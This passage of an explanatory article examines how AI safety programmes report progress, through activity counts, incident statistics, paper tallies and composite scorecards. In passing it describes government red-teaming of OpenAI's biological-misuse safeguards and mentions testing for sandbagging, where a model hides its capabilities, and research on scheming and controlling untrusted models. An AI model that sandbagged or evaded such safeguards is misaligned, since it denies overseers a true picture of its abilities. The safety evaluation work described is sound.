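# Composite scorecards and activity counts as measures of progress in AI safety programmes

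## What counts as progress in safety work, and what can be observed of it?

AI safety is the work of reducing the chance that artificial intelligence causes serious harm, either because people misuse it or because systems behave in ways their makers did not intend. A safety programme is any organised effort to do this, and four types of organisation run most of them. Companies that build AI models test them and add safeguards. Government institutes test the companies' models from outside and advise ministers. One of the best documented is the UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Funders pay for other people's research. One example is the Alignment Project, whose total funding the UK AI Security Institute put at £27 million when it announced the first grantees in February 2026. Training schemes prepare students and people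 from other careers for jobs in the field.

Each of these has to account to somebody. A company publishes for customers, investors and regulators, a training scheme for its donors and future applicants, and a funder for its own backers. A government institute has more audiences. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists the rest of the UK government, the US government, national security bodies and model developers among those who receive the institute's findings. Parliament also seeks evidence from the institute. On 7 September 2026 the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director to press for a meeting it had first requested in July, because it needed the evidence to finish an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce.

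All these readers want to know, in some form, whether the money and effort have made the world any safer. Nobody can answer that directly. Progress reports describe things that are easier to observe, and when reading one it helps to know how closely those things relate to the harm the programme exists to prevent.

### From money to avoided harm

People who evaluate public programmes have a standard vocabulary for that distance. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) comes from development aid, but the OECD considers it suitable for any field of public policy. Its terms form a chain from inputs to impacts. Inputs are the money, people, equipment and institutions that a programme draws on. Activities are the work that turns inputs into outputs, which are products and services. Outcomes are the short-term and medium-term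 effects of the outputs, and impacts are the wider and more lasting effects.

The W.K. Kellogg Foundation's *Logic Model Development Guide* (2004), written for projects the American charity funds, presents the same chain as a series of if-then steps. If a programme has its resources, it can carry out its activities; if it carries them out, it will "hopefully" deliver the products it intended; if it delivers them, the participants will benefit; and if they benefit, changes in organisations or communities "might be expected to occur". The hedges are warranted because every step is an assumption that may fail, and a programme can do everything it planned without producing any of the later changes.

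Institutions disagree about where the borders between the links lie. *Outcomes and Impacts of Development Interventions* compared the definitions that different institutions use and identified 16 distinct elements in them. Suppose an AI training scheme reports that forty participants learned to run safety tests. The OECD counts a change in skills that the activities produce as an output, while the Kellogg Foundation lists changes in participants' knowledge and skills under outcomes. The stricter reading is more useful for AI safety. Under that reading, an outcome is a change in risk or in somebody's conduct, so new skills remain an output until people use them.

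For example, a government institute might test a company's model. The institute pays for staff and computing time (inputs). The staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how easily its safeguards fail (activity). They find flaws and report them to the company (output). The company repairs the flaws before it releases the model (outcome). Someone who would have used one of those flaws to hurt people then cannot do so (lasting effect).

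A real case followed most of this sequence. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the UK institute began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, with its agreement, and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute's testers wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to engineering fixes, changes in how OpenAI enforces its policies, and further training of the classifiers that screen for dangerous content. OpenAI also counted more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns. According to OpenAI, the UK institute judged the safeguards substantially stronger by the end, because building a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned the attacker.

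There are numbers for the hours and the reports. People who took part in the work judged the strength of the safeguards. There is no figure for harm avoided, and it is hard to see where one could have come from.

The link "fixed before release" also needs care. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan described the work as finding vulnerabilities and fixing them "before they are widely used". That fits some of the OpenAI work better than the rest. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked the product after its release and found two serious security flaws. OpenAI repaired both within one business day of CAISI reporting them. A tally of "flaws found and fixed" would count these together with flaws that never reached the public, although users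 were exposed for a time only in the CAISI case.

A team controls its outputs but not the results that follow. The OECD defines outputs as "within the control of the implementing team and attributable to it". An institute can find a flaw in a model, for example, but only the company can fix it. The UK institute's research agenda names three "routes to impact": keeping policymakers informed so that they can intervene well, turning findings into standards and protocols, and working with developers on particular improvements. Each route depends on a decision by someone outside the institute. As one would expect, most of the ten achievements that the institute's director listed in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) were activities and outputs. They included testing more than 30 models, releasing new software tools, running exercises with officials and forming a research partnership with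 Google DeepMind. He also claimed an outcome, that the institute had helped to fix critical vulnerabilities, but gave no estimate of the harm avoided.

### Why the far end of the chain is hard to see

The UK institute chooses its research areas partly by their potential for severe and widespread harm. Such events are rare, so a run of years without one is weak evidence that a safety programme works. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe has a 5 per cent chance of happening in any year and that a programme halves this to 2.5 per cent. The chance of five years in a row without a catastrophe is 0.95⁵, about 77 per cent, without the programme, and 0.975⁵, about 88 per cent, with it. Five such years are likely either way, so seeing them multiplies the odds that the programme works by only 1.14. After twenty such years the factor is still below 1.7.

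Road crashes happen every day, so researchers can track their rate and try to explain a fall in it. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a US government estimate that 613,501 lives were saved on the roads between 1960 and 2012. It also describes how an American database of vaccine side effects helped to reveal myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid vaccination, which led to a warning and a change in the recommended dose for boys and young men. The database could help reveal this uncommon harm because a great many people had received the vaccine and there was a system to collect reports, but these conditions are of little help with a harm that may happen once or never.

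Even where harm is common enough to count, measuring how much a programme prevented requires an estimate of how much would have occurred without it. Evaluators call this the counterfactual, which the OECD defines as the situation that would hypothetically prevail if there were no programme. They usually estimate it with a control group that goes without the programme. No such comparison exists for the UK institute's testing of GPT-5. OpenAI's own staff might have found the same flaws a week later, or no attacker might ever have found them. OpenAI's account gives reason to suspect the latter. It says the company gave the UK testers internal documents, a view of its safety monitors' reasoning and accounts that it would not ban, which let them find failures that malicious users would have struggled to reach. This access made the testing more productive, but it also made each flaw weaker evidence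 of a harm averted. A training scheme can make a better comparison by following the careers of applicants it narrowly turned away, though some of them will find another way into the field.

The effects of safety work can also take years to appear. The Kellogg Foundation expects short-term outcomes within one to three years, longer-term outcomes within four to six, and impact after about seven to ten, often when the funding has already ended. On that timetable, an institute founded in November 2023 would have its impact between late 2030 and late 2033. The timetable was designed for social programmes, and some safety work clearly has effects sooner. For example, flaws that CAISI found were repaired in one day. Training and basic research are probably closer to Kellogg's timetable, so funders have to decide on next year's grants before the effects of that work appear.

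A before-and-after comparison of harm needs a stable baseline, but AI capabilities keep changing. The UK AI Security Institute found that models completed 9 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50 per cent two years later. Success on its tests of self-replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers, rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. The institute also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. If better safeguards halved the share of misuse attempts that succeed while more capable models tripled the number of attempts, harm would rise by half, and the safeguards would appear to have failed even though they worked.

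### Counts, indexes and the words for them

Because the last links can't be observed, people measure proxies and indicators instead. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. For example, the effort that expert testers need to break a safeguard is a proxy for the effort a real attacker would need. Proxies can lose their value once people treat them as targets, an effect known as Goodhart's law. An indicator is a single observable quantity or yes/no question that serves as evidence about something harder to observe. One example is whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release. The OECD's glossary warns that an indicator is "always approximate only" and needs interpretation even when assessed accurately.

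An activity count is a tally of things done or produced, such as "more than 30 models tested", with no weighting by importance. Counts are easy to check but hard to compare because their units are loosely defined. In an older interview with Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, asked what would have happened if car makers had each measured engine power in their own unit instead of agreeing on horsepower. Counts of "evaluations" have this problem, since one evaluation may take an afternoon while another takes a team of specialists several months. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* made a related complaint that developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality or consistency.

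A composite index is a single number made by putting several indicators on a common scale, weighting them and combining them. An example would be a rating of AI companies that gave 40 per cent of the marks for testing, 30 for security and 30 for openness. A scorecard is a published table of scores by company or programme and by topic, such as letter grades for five AI companies on each of those topics, with or without an overall score. A profile shows the indicators side by side without combining them, as when the UK institute gives one figure for cyber tasks and another for self-replication. Clark made the standard argument for profiles in his interview when he pointed out that a facial recognition system may do reasonably well on a score that blends all social groups and still be "weirdly bad" at recognising one of them.

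Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is named after. Weidinger and colleagues use the example of misinformation. The risk depends on whether a model's statements are true, which can be tested by checking its output; on whether people believe them, which requires an experiment with users; and on how they spread, which requires an analysis of the wider system. A test called "misinformation risk" that checked only factual accuracy would miss the second and third factors. This kind of gap is common. Weidinger and colleagues cite a survey which found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6 per cent of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with the system.

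The meaning of "safety" can also change. Car makers and lawmakers first attributed road deaths to driver error and responded with licences and laws against drunk driving. Later they turned to the car's design and its "crashworthiness", a notion that in Europe grew to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. The same car could be safe under the earlier meaning and unsafe under the later one. The meaning of "safety" can vary at least as much in a rating of AI companies, so it matters a good deal what the rating's designers took the word to cover.

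Activity counts and composite indexes are both proxies, and they differ mainly in who judges importance. A count leaves that judgement to the reader. Beaumont's review, for example, reports "dozens" of vulnerabilities from work on biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic and 62,000 from an exercise with the security firm Grey Swan. The thousandfold difference doesn't measure the relative importance of the two. To judge that, a reader has to know something about both, and most readers of a progress report do not. An index's designer makes the judgement beforehand, by choosing the indicators and setting the weights. This spares a busy minister the work, but it also decides for the minister a question on which informed people disagree.

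The two kinds of measure can coincide. A simple composite index has the form

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is an indicator on a scale from 0 to 1 and each w is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Let every x be the answer to a yes/no question, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let every weight be 1/n. The score is then the number of yes answers divided by the number of questions. A company with 62 yes answers out of 100 scores 0.62, and the index is a count. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI developers disclose, is a sum of yes/no answers in this way. Its designers still had to judge importance, because they decided which questions to ask. In any index of this type, a topic that the designers split into ten questions carries ten times the weight of a topic that they cover with one.

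## What do activity counts show?

Most of the figures that AI safety programmes publish are counts of tests run, people trained, papers published or incidents recorded. Counts need no weights, but they depend heavily on the choice of what to count.

### Tests run and people trained

The *Fourth progress report* (2024) from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) illustrates what a young institute can count. When the institute's chair joined the government in June 2023, the technology department had one AI researcher. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. The chair listed them among the "outward signs of progress", along with the 28 countries that had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park and plans for an office in San Francisco. In the OECD's terms, researchers and offices are inputs. They were still worth reporting in 2024, because an institute with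 one researcher could have tested very little, but headcount becomes less informative once an institute has its staff.

The number of models tested is an output. Ilott and Leung reported in *Our First Year* that the institute evaluated 16 models in its first year, which ended in November 2024. By December 2025 the total had passed 30, and Beaumont presented it under a heading saying that the institute had tested more systems than ever before. A running total can't fall, so that heading would be true after any year in which the institute tested anything. The institute tested at least 15 models in the thirteen months after its first year, which is roughly the same pace. The count doesn't show the work done per model, which may well have grown, since during 2025 the institute deepened several of its sets of tests, built a new one for early signs of self-replication and experimented with ways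 to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is.

A reader also can't tell from the number how the models performed. Ilott and Leung stressed that the tests are not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorses a model as safe. They also said that the institute can't publish all its results, because many contain sensitive material. Outsiders therefore sometimes know that a test took place but not what it found.

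Training schemes count the people they train. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, reported in a recent call for applicants that it had trained more than 500 researchers, who had co-authored more than 200 papers. It also reported that 80 per cent of those who finished before 2025 now work directly in AI safety or security. The placement figure is the most useful of these because taking a job in the field, unlike attending a course, is a change in behaviour. But the figure depends on which alumni are included. When MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme, it gave about 80 per cent for "alumni" in general, with no cut-off date. Leaving out recent graduates who are still looking for work is reasonable, but a placement rate for older cohorts is not the same as a rate for all alumni.

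The definition of success has varied too. According to the call for applicants, a tenth of the older alumni had co-founded AI safety start-ups that were still active. Ryan Kidd, answering potential donors on behalf of MATS, gave the same 10 per cent for alumni who had founded AI safety organisations "or teams", although founding a team inside an existing organisation is a smaller undertaking. In a review of its spring 2024 extension programme, MATS reported that 75 per cent of scholars had published results, counting forum posts and computer code as well as papers. Of those who published, 57 per cent had work accepted at a conference, or about 43 per cent of all scholars.

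Placement figures also depend on who answers the survey. MATS (2026) warned that the 123 respondents to an alumni survey had chosen to take part and were disproportionately engaged and successful. Suppose a scheme has 100 alumni, 60 of them reply, and 48 of those work in AI safety. The scheme can report 80 per cent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 48 per cent, if none of the other 40 work in the field, to 88 per cent, if all of them do.

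### How many safety papers are there?

Early counts of AI safety papers were broad. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three academic databases for work published up to 2019 and found a marked rise from 2015. They adjusted their search terms until about 90 per cent of a sample of the results were relevant. *Expert Systems with Applications* had more papers on technical safety than any other journal, with 249, and 929 of the papers they found carried the keyword "fuzzy systems", an older branch of AI. They warned that the count might rise simply because there were more journals and conferences. They also noted that some groups, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had decided for security reasons not to publish most of their work.

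Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted papers by laboratory instead. They found 80 technical safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by approach. Of these, 31 were about better ways of training models on human feedback, and 19 were attempts to read a model's internal workings. Only one involved building a deliberately misbehaving model to study it, and none dealt with keeping an untrustworthy model under control.

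These figures cover only the work that companies chose to publish as papers. Delaney and colleagues left out unpublished work and results published in other forms, and they pointed out that a company may keep safety research to itself to avoid helping competitors or attackers, or because writing a paper is a chore. They also had to correct their first count because a fault in their code had excluded relevant papers. The largest category covers training on human feedback, which began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more useful, so a company has commercial reasons to work on it. A count of 31 papers doesn't show how much of that work the company would have done anyway.

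The most recent count is much larger. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, a 38-fold increase. Over the same period, though, the conferences themselves grew, from 6,946 accepted papers to 20,160. As a share of accepted papers, safety rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent, which is a 13-fold increase. The two figures fit together as follows:

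growth in safety papers = growth in all papers × growth in safety's share

37.7 = 2.9 × 13.0

If safety had kept its 2020 share, there would have been about 99 safety papers in 2025. Some of the growth in the total also occurred because two of the ten conferences did not take place in 2020. The denominator matters even more clearly for AI ethics, which Silva counted in the same way. Ethics papers almost quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213, but their share of accepted papers rose only from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent. A research group could therefore cite the counts as evidence of momentum in AI ethics, even though a critic could use the shares to argue that the field is neglected.

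The number of safety papers shows how much safety research exists, but their share of all AI papers is better for judging whether the field's priorities have changed. Neither shows whether safety work is keeping up with the risk. That would require dividing the count by something like the capability or use of AI systems, and there is no agreed unit for either.

The multiple is also sensitive to small classification errors because it starts from only 34 papers. If the classification had missed ten safety papers in 2020, the true rise would be 29-fold, and if it had wrongly included ten, the rise would be 53-fold. The number of safety papers grew eightfold in the two years from 2023, when there were 160, and their share grew a little over fourfold.

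The rule for what counts as a safety paper matters even more. Silva counted only research on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, a narrow definition taken from the safety policies of the leading AI companies. Silva put work on making ordinary image classifiers more robust in a separate class. One language model screened each title and abstract and kept any paper that might qualify, which gave 3,172 candidates over the six years. A second model then removed papers that only touched on safety, leaving 2,182.

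Silva reports that the candidates' share of accepted papers ran about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the final share in every year, and concludes that the trend does not depend on how generous the first step was. That is true of the trend's direction and of the rise in percentage points, but not of the multiple. Adding 1.5 points to both ends turns a rise from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent into one from about 2 to about 8 per cent, so a 13-fold increase becomes a fourfold one. The stricter figure is probably better, because the first step let in some papers that don't belong. But the difference between the two figures depends on the second step, which was also the least reliable part of the method. When another language model repeated that step, it gave the same answer as the original on 85 per cent of papers, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where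 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). One of the study's authors then reviewed 34 papers on which the models disagreed and sided with the original model on 29.

Other researchers define safety research differently. Silva compared the results with an earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller, who counted robustness and explainability as safety. Of the 1,882 papers in both collections that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva's first step classed only 27.3 per cent as safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used keywords to find papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences, all among Silva's ten. Its "security and safety" category had 168 papers in 2020, five times Silva's number, and 641 in 2025, half Silva's number.

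| Count | 2020 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva, safety papers | 34 | 1,282 | 38-fold |
| Silva, share of accepted papers | 0.5% | 6.4% | 13-fold |
| Silva, share before the second step (approximate) | 2% | 8% | 4-fold |
| Stanford HAI, security and safety papers | 168 | 641 | 4-fold |

Stanford HAI also found that responsible AI as a whole, which includes privacy and fairness, has stayed at around 8 per cent of accepted papers at the general AI conferences since 2019. Evidence available in 2026 can therefore show both that safety research has grown rapidly and that the broader field has grown only as fast as the conferences, because the two findings describe different sets of papers.

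Interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), attempts to break models' safeguards and training models to behave as intended make up 72 per cent of Silva's 2,182 safety papers. Only 28 deal with controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk, although these are the dangers that feature most in the public case for AI safety. This is probably partly because such work appears in company reports, preprints and workshops, which Silva did not include. Silva set out to test whether safety research addresses harm to Black people, and found that none of the 2,182 papers names a Black community in its abstract. Silva checked the wording of each abstract as well as the classes because the definition puts most research on discrimination in the ethics class.

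### Incidents and chance

Incident counts are closer to a safety programme's goal than counts of work done, because they record harm and near misses. However, any one company or product usually has few incidents, so its count varies a good deal by chance.

Suppose a company records four incidents one year and nine the next. The count has more than doubled, and it is tempting to look for a cause. Assume instead that the underlying rate hasn't changed, that people used the product equally in both years (equal exposure) and that the incidents are independent of each other. Each of the 13 incidents was then as likely to fall in one year as in the other, so the question is how often 13 tosses of a fair coin give nine heads or more. There are 8,192 possible sequences. Of these, 715 have nine heads, 286 have ten, 78 have eleven, 13 have twelve and one has thirteen:

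(715 + 286 + 78 + 13 + 1) / 8,192 = 0.133

A fall from nine to four would have been just as surprising, so statisticians double this probability to get a two-sided p-value of about 0.27. This is the chance of seeing a change at least this large, in either direction, if the underlying incident rate stayed the same. The rise is therefore weak evidence of a real deterioration. Starting from four, the company would need to record at least 13 incidents in the second year for the p-value to fall below the conventional threshold of 0.05. A rise from 40 to 90 has the same proportions as a rise from 4 to 9, but chance alone would produce a change that large less than once in 10,000 times.

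The same arithmetic makes it difficult to show that a programme is working. If a programme cut the expected number of incidents from eight a year to four, comparing the year before with the year after would usually not be enough to distinguish the improvement from luck.

Workplace safety researchers have had this problem for longer. American companies report recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about a year's work for 100 full-time employees. In 2020 Matthew Hallowell and colleagues argued that this rate is a poor guide to how safe a company is, because so much of it is due to chance. For example, a company with 1,000 full-time workers and a true rate of 1.0 can expect ten injuries a year. By chance alone, the number will be between 4 and 17 in about 97 per cent of years, so the published rate could be 0.4 one year and 1.7 another while the workplace stayed the same. Measuring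 the rate to within 0.1 either way, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 384 injuries, or some 77 million working hours, which this company would need 38 years to accumulate.

Estimating the rate of AI incidents would require a similar number of events, whatever the unit of exposure. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025. With a full year of recorded incidents worldwide, the underlying rate can be estimated to within about 10 per cent at best. The estimate for a single company, based only on its share of those incidents, would be much less precise.

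### Why better reporting raises the count

According to Stanford HAI, the database's 362 incidents in 2025 compared with 233 in 2024, a rise of 55 per cent, and the annual number had stayed below 100 until 2022. Chance can't explain an increase of that size. But there is more than one other explanation, because the number of incidents that a database records is a product:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share that somebody reports

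The increase in recorded incidents may reflect more use of AI, more incidents per use or more reporting. If people reported 20 per cent of incidents in 2024 and 31 per cent in 2025, reporting would account for the whole increase. If the use of AI doubled while the share of incidents reported stayed the same, incidents per use would have fallen by 22 per cent. Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to choose between the explanations, and Stanford HAI does not try to separate them.

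The method of collection affects how many incidents are counted. Human editors at the AI Incident Database review each submission, which gives better records but slows additions and favours prominent cases and English-language media. The OECD's monitor searches the news automatically in several languages. It found 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Stanford HAI notes that both counts rise sharply, which is some evidence that the increase is not due only to one set of editors. But both depend on news coverage, so both would also rise if journalists became more interested in AI.

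Surveys can count AI incidents without relying on journalists to report them. In a survey by McKinsey and the AI Index, the share of organisations that said they had experienced an AI incident was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that had incidents, the share reporting between three and five rose from 30 to 50 per cent. The survey therefore does not show incidents spreading to more organisations, but those affected seem to have had more of them. However, organisations can only report the incidents they have noticed.

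Incident counts are hard to interpret because a good safety programme often improves reporting. For example, if a company makes it easy for staff to report problems and stops blaming those who do, the share of incidents reported might double while the true number falls by a quarter. The recorded number would then rise by half. A rival that discourages reports can show a falling count without preventing any incidents. Rewarding low incident counts is therefore likely to reduce reports, whether or not it reduces incidents.

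### Work done in the name of safety

A more basic objection to counting tests, courses and papers, also from workplace research, is that an organisation can do a great deal of safety work without making its operations any safer. Drew Rae and David Provan's *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019) distinguishes two things that organisations tend to confuse. Safety work is what an organisation does in the name of safety, such as training sessions, audits and risk assessments. The safety of work is whether people come to harm during the organisation's ordinary business. An engineer who redesigns a dangerous machine for other reasons can improve the safety of work without doing any safety work.

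Testing a model before release is safety work, but how safe the model is depends on what it does once people are using it. OpenAI's repairs after the UK institute's testing are a case where testing plainly contributed to safety in use. Much published research is further removed from use. In Silva's count, 94 per cent of safety papers rely on automated measurements of models. Only 0.8 per cent draw on evidence from systems in use, compared with 4.8 per cent of ethics papers. This research may still improve safety later, but the papers contain little evidence about whether deployed systems have become safer.

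The business survey gives a rough picture of both quantities. Between 2024 and 2025 the share of organisations with no responsible AI policy fell from 24 to 11 per cent, so safety work became more common. The share that reported an incident stayed at 8 per cent. The policies may still have worked, since they may have helped organisations notice incidents they would previously have missed, and the use of AI was growing. More respondents than the year before said that their policies had reduced the number of incidents. But a report that gave only the number of new policies would have left out the incident figures, which matter most to the people affected.

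### The case for counting

Counts still have some advantages. One is that other people can check them. Delaney and colleagues listed their 80 papers and the category of each in a public spreadsheet, so readers can point out any paper they think is in the wrong category. They were also able to find and fix their coding error and publish a corrected count. Without a public list, a total such as "more than 200 papers" is much harder to verify.

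People who disagree about priorities can also use the same counts. Someone who thinks interpretability is the key to AI safety and someone who thinks it is a distraction can both accept that Delaney and colleagues found 19 papers on it. They would not accept the same weight for it in an index, and to include the count, the index's designer must also decide how to convert it into points.

The strongest argument for counts is that they expose inactivity. Low counts are more informative than high ones, because a hundred tests may not have made a model safer, but if nobody ran any tests, nobody can have found and fixed flaws through testing. Delaney and colleagues used their counts to look for approaches with few or no papers where companies also had little commercial or regulatory reason to do more. They found three: deliberately misbehaving test models, the safety of many AI systems interacting,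 and systems that are safe by design. They concluded that these might progress slowly without outside money or effort, which is useful for a funder to know. Stanford HAI's table of seven leading models and nine public tests of responsible AI also shows gaps. Most of the cells are empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had published results on more than two of the tests.

However, a count of zero is only as reliable as the search behind it. Stanford HAI cautions that the companies do run safety tests internally but don't publish the results in a comparable form, so the empty cells are evidence only of missing disclosure. For the same reason, the single paper on biological risk in Silva's count is weak evidence that hardly anyone works on the subject.

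Finally, people who run programmes need counts for planning. The UK AI Security Institute announced 60 projects in the first round of its Alignment Project, and someone must read the reports from each. MATS supports about 100 fellows twice a year and, according to Kidd, wants to raise this to 120, which will require more mentors and housing. The AI Incident Database needs enough editors to review submissions, and the number of submissions is the right guide to how many it needs, whether or not AI is becoming more dangerous.

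## How is a composite scorecard put together?

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) divides the work of building a composite index into ten steps. The first seven are to define the concept, choose indicators, treat missing data, check how the indicators relate to one another, normalise them (put them on a common scale), weight and combine them, and test how far the result depends on these choices. The last three are to trace the score back to the underlying data, compare it with other measures and present it. The OECD had country comparisons in mind, but the steps are the same for companies or programmes.

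Following the steps doesn't settle whether an index is worth having. The OECD considers building an index more a craft than a science, and it describes a long dispute over whether to combine indicators into a single number. Supporters think a single number captures something real and gets the attention of the press and policymakers. Opponents would stop at a good set of separate indicators because they regard the weights as arbitrary.

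### Deciding what the score should measure

The OECD advises designers to decide what they want to measure before looking at the data they have. Its example is an innovation index that combines research spending, which is an input, with the number of new products, which is an output. To measure how well a country innovates, the index should include only the number of new products, or the number per unit of spending. A safety scorecard that adds staff numbers to the share of flaws repaired makes the same mistake of mixing inputs with outputs. Designers may be tempted to include staff numbers because they are easy to find.

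One way to decide what a scorecard should measure is to base it on an existing agreement. The OECD (2026) did this in the OECD.AI Index, which compares the AI policies and capabilities of its member countries. The index has five components, one for each of the five recommendations to policymakers in the OECD AI Principles, which member governments adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024. A government has little reason to object to being compared on recommendations it has already accepted. But the index leaves out anything the recommendations leave out, and a high score indicates that a country has followed the recommendations, not that they work. The OECD does not intend the index to rank countries or to be an absolute measure of implementation. Someone rating AI companies could similarly base the score on commitments the companies have signed.

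Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, start from human rights instead. They rate 135 countries on 38 indicators covering government policy on AI, the work of civil society, and background conditions such as the rule of law. They acknowledge that the index records whether policies and programmes exist, not whether they achieve their aims.

Once the concept is defined, a scorecard needs rules for what counts. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes an AI Pluralism Index, which rates AI developers on how far the people affected by their systems can influence them. The index gives credit only for practices that leave public evidence, and it has rules to stop developers from inflating their counts. For example, a language counts as supported only if the developer offers at least three of four things in it: the interface, the help pages, the policies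 and safety notices, and a channel for appeals. Mushkani also had to decide whether a high count should raise or lower a score. Disclosing incidents does not lower a developer's score, and it raises the score if the developer also publishes an analysis of what went wrong. This avoids rewarding developers that discourage reports.

### Missing data

Gaps in the data are often not random. The OECD gives the example of high-income households, which are less likely to report their income. Likewise, an AI company that has done badly on a safety test has more reason to withhold the result than one that has done well. No statistical test can confirm such a pattern in the gaps, because the test would need the missing values.

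When data are missing, designers can drop the incomplete cases, fill each gap with an estimate, or fill it with several estimates to show the uncertainty. Adeleke and colleagues generally filled gaps with the average for countries in the same region and income group. The 15 indicators they took from outside sources covered 96 per cent of countries on average, so filling the gaps made little difference for most countries. But Palestine lacked eight of the 15 values, and its rank moved by at least ten places depending on how they treated the gaps. The method would suit AI companies less well because there are few of them, and a company that doesn't publish a result probably differs from those that do.

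Mushkani treats unknown values in two ways and publishes both results. The "evidence" score counts every unknown indicator as zero. The "known-only" score averages only the indicators that have evidence, which has the same effect as assuming that the developer does as well on the unknown indicators as on the known ones.

Suppose that a developer deserves 1 on five indicators and 0.2 on another five. If it publishes everything, both scores are 0.6. If it withholds the five bad results, its known-only score rises to 1.0 and its evidence score falls to 0.5. A developer can therefore raise its known-only score by hiding bad results. It cannot raise its evidence score this way, but it gets no credit in that score for good work it has not published. Mushkani therefore also reports coverage, which is the share of indicators with evidence (50 per cent here), and an upper limit that counts every unknown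 as 1, which gives this developer a range of 0.5 to 1.0. Mushkani recommends the evidence score for safety-critical uses, and the known-only score together with the range for research.

### Putting different units on one scale

The remaining steps are easiest to follow with an example. Suppose that programme A runs 45 evaluations in a year and developers fix 20 per cent of the flaws it finds. Programme B runs 20 evaluations and developers fix 60 per cent of its findings. Evaluations and percentages have different units, so the designer first has to normalise them. The most common methods include min-max scaling and z-scores:

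min-max score = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

z-score = (value − average) / standard deviation

Min-max scaling puts every indicator between 0 and 1. If the designer sets the limits at 0 and 50 for evaluations and at 0 and 100 per cent for findings fixed, A scores 0.9 on evaluations and 0.2 on findings fixed, and B scores 0.4 and 0.6. A z-score measures how many standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread) a value lies above or below the group's average.

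The limits in min-max scaling can also be the lowest and highest values in the data. Adeleke and colleagues compared each country's points for AI policy with the possible maximum of 22, but scaled the outside statistics between the worst and best countries in the sample. Limits taken from the data can exaggerate small differences. If five companies fix between 90 and 92 per cent of their flaws, the company at 90 scores 0 and the company at 92 scores 1.

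Observed limits also make each score depend on which other programmes are in the group. With only A and B in the data, A has the most evaluations and the lowest share fixed, so it scores 1 for evaluations and 0 for fixing, while B scores 0 and 1. With equal weights, they tie at 0.50. If a third programme joins with 70 evaluations and 40 per cent fixed, A's evaluation score drops to 0.5 and B leads A by 0.50 to 0.25. If the third programme instead has 30 evaluations and 100 per cent fixed, B's score for fixing drops to 0.5 and A leads B by 0.50 to 0.25. Z-scores also depend on the group, so they can produce similar reversals even when A's and B's own results stay the same.

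Another common method divides each value by the leader's, but the results can depend on the unit of measurement. The OECD applies this method to an invented index of temperature and humidity in two countries. From one year to the next, the first country's score rises very slightly if the temperatures are in Celsius and falls if they are in Fahrenheit, because the two scales have different zero points. Min-max scores are the same in either unit.

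Counts raise a further problem, because the hundredth item is rarely worth as much as the first. Mushkani deals with this by converting a count c with logarithms:

score = log(1 + c) / log(1 + reference value), up to a maximum of 1

The reference value is the 95th percentile, so the top 5 per cent of developers get full marks. If that value is 50, a developer scores 0.18 for the first item and 0.61 for the first ten together (log 11 / log 51). Going from 40 items to 50 adds only 0.06, so a developer gains little by adding to an already high count. On this scale, programme A would score 0.97 for its 45 evaluations and B would score 0.77 for its 20, a much smaller gap than 0.9 to 0.4.

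The curve is still an assumption about value. It may suit supported languages, where the first few reach most users. It would suit safety tests less well if the worst flaws were found by the rarer and harder tests, which a programme tends to add last.

### The exchange rate between indicators

The usual way to combine scores is the weighted sum described earlier, also called the weighted arithmetic mean. With fixed limits of 50 evaluations and 100 per cent, and with equal weights, the two programmes score:

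A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

B: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50

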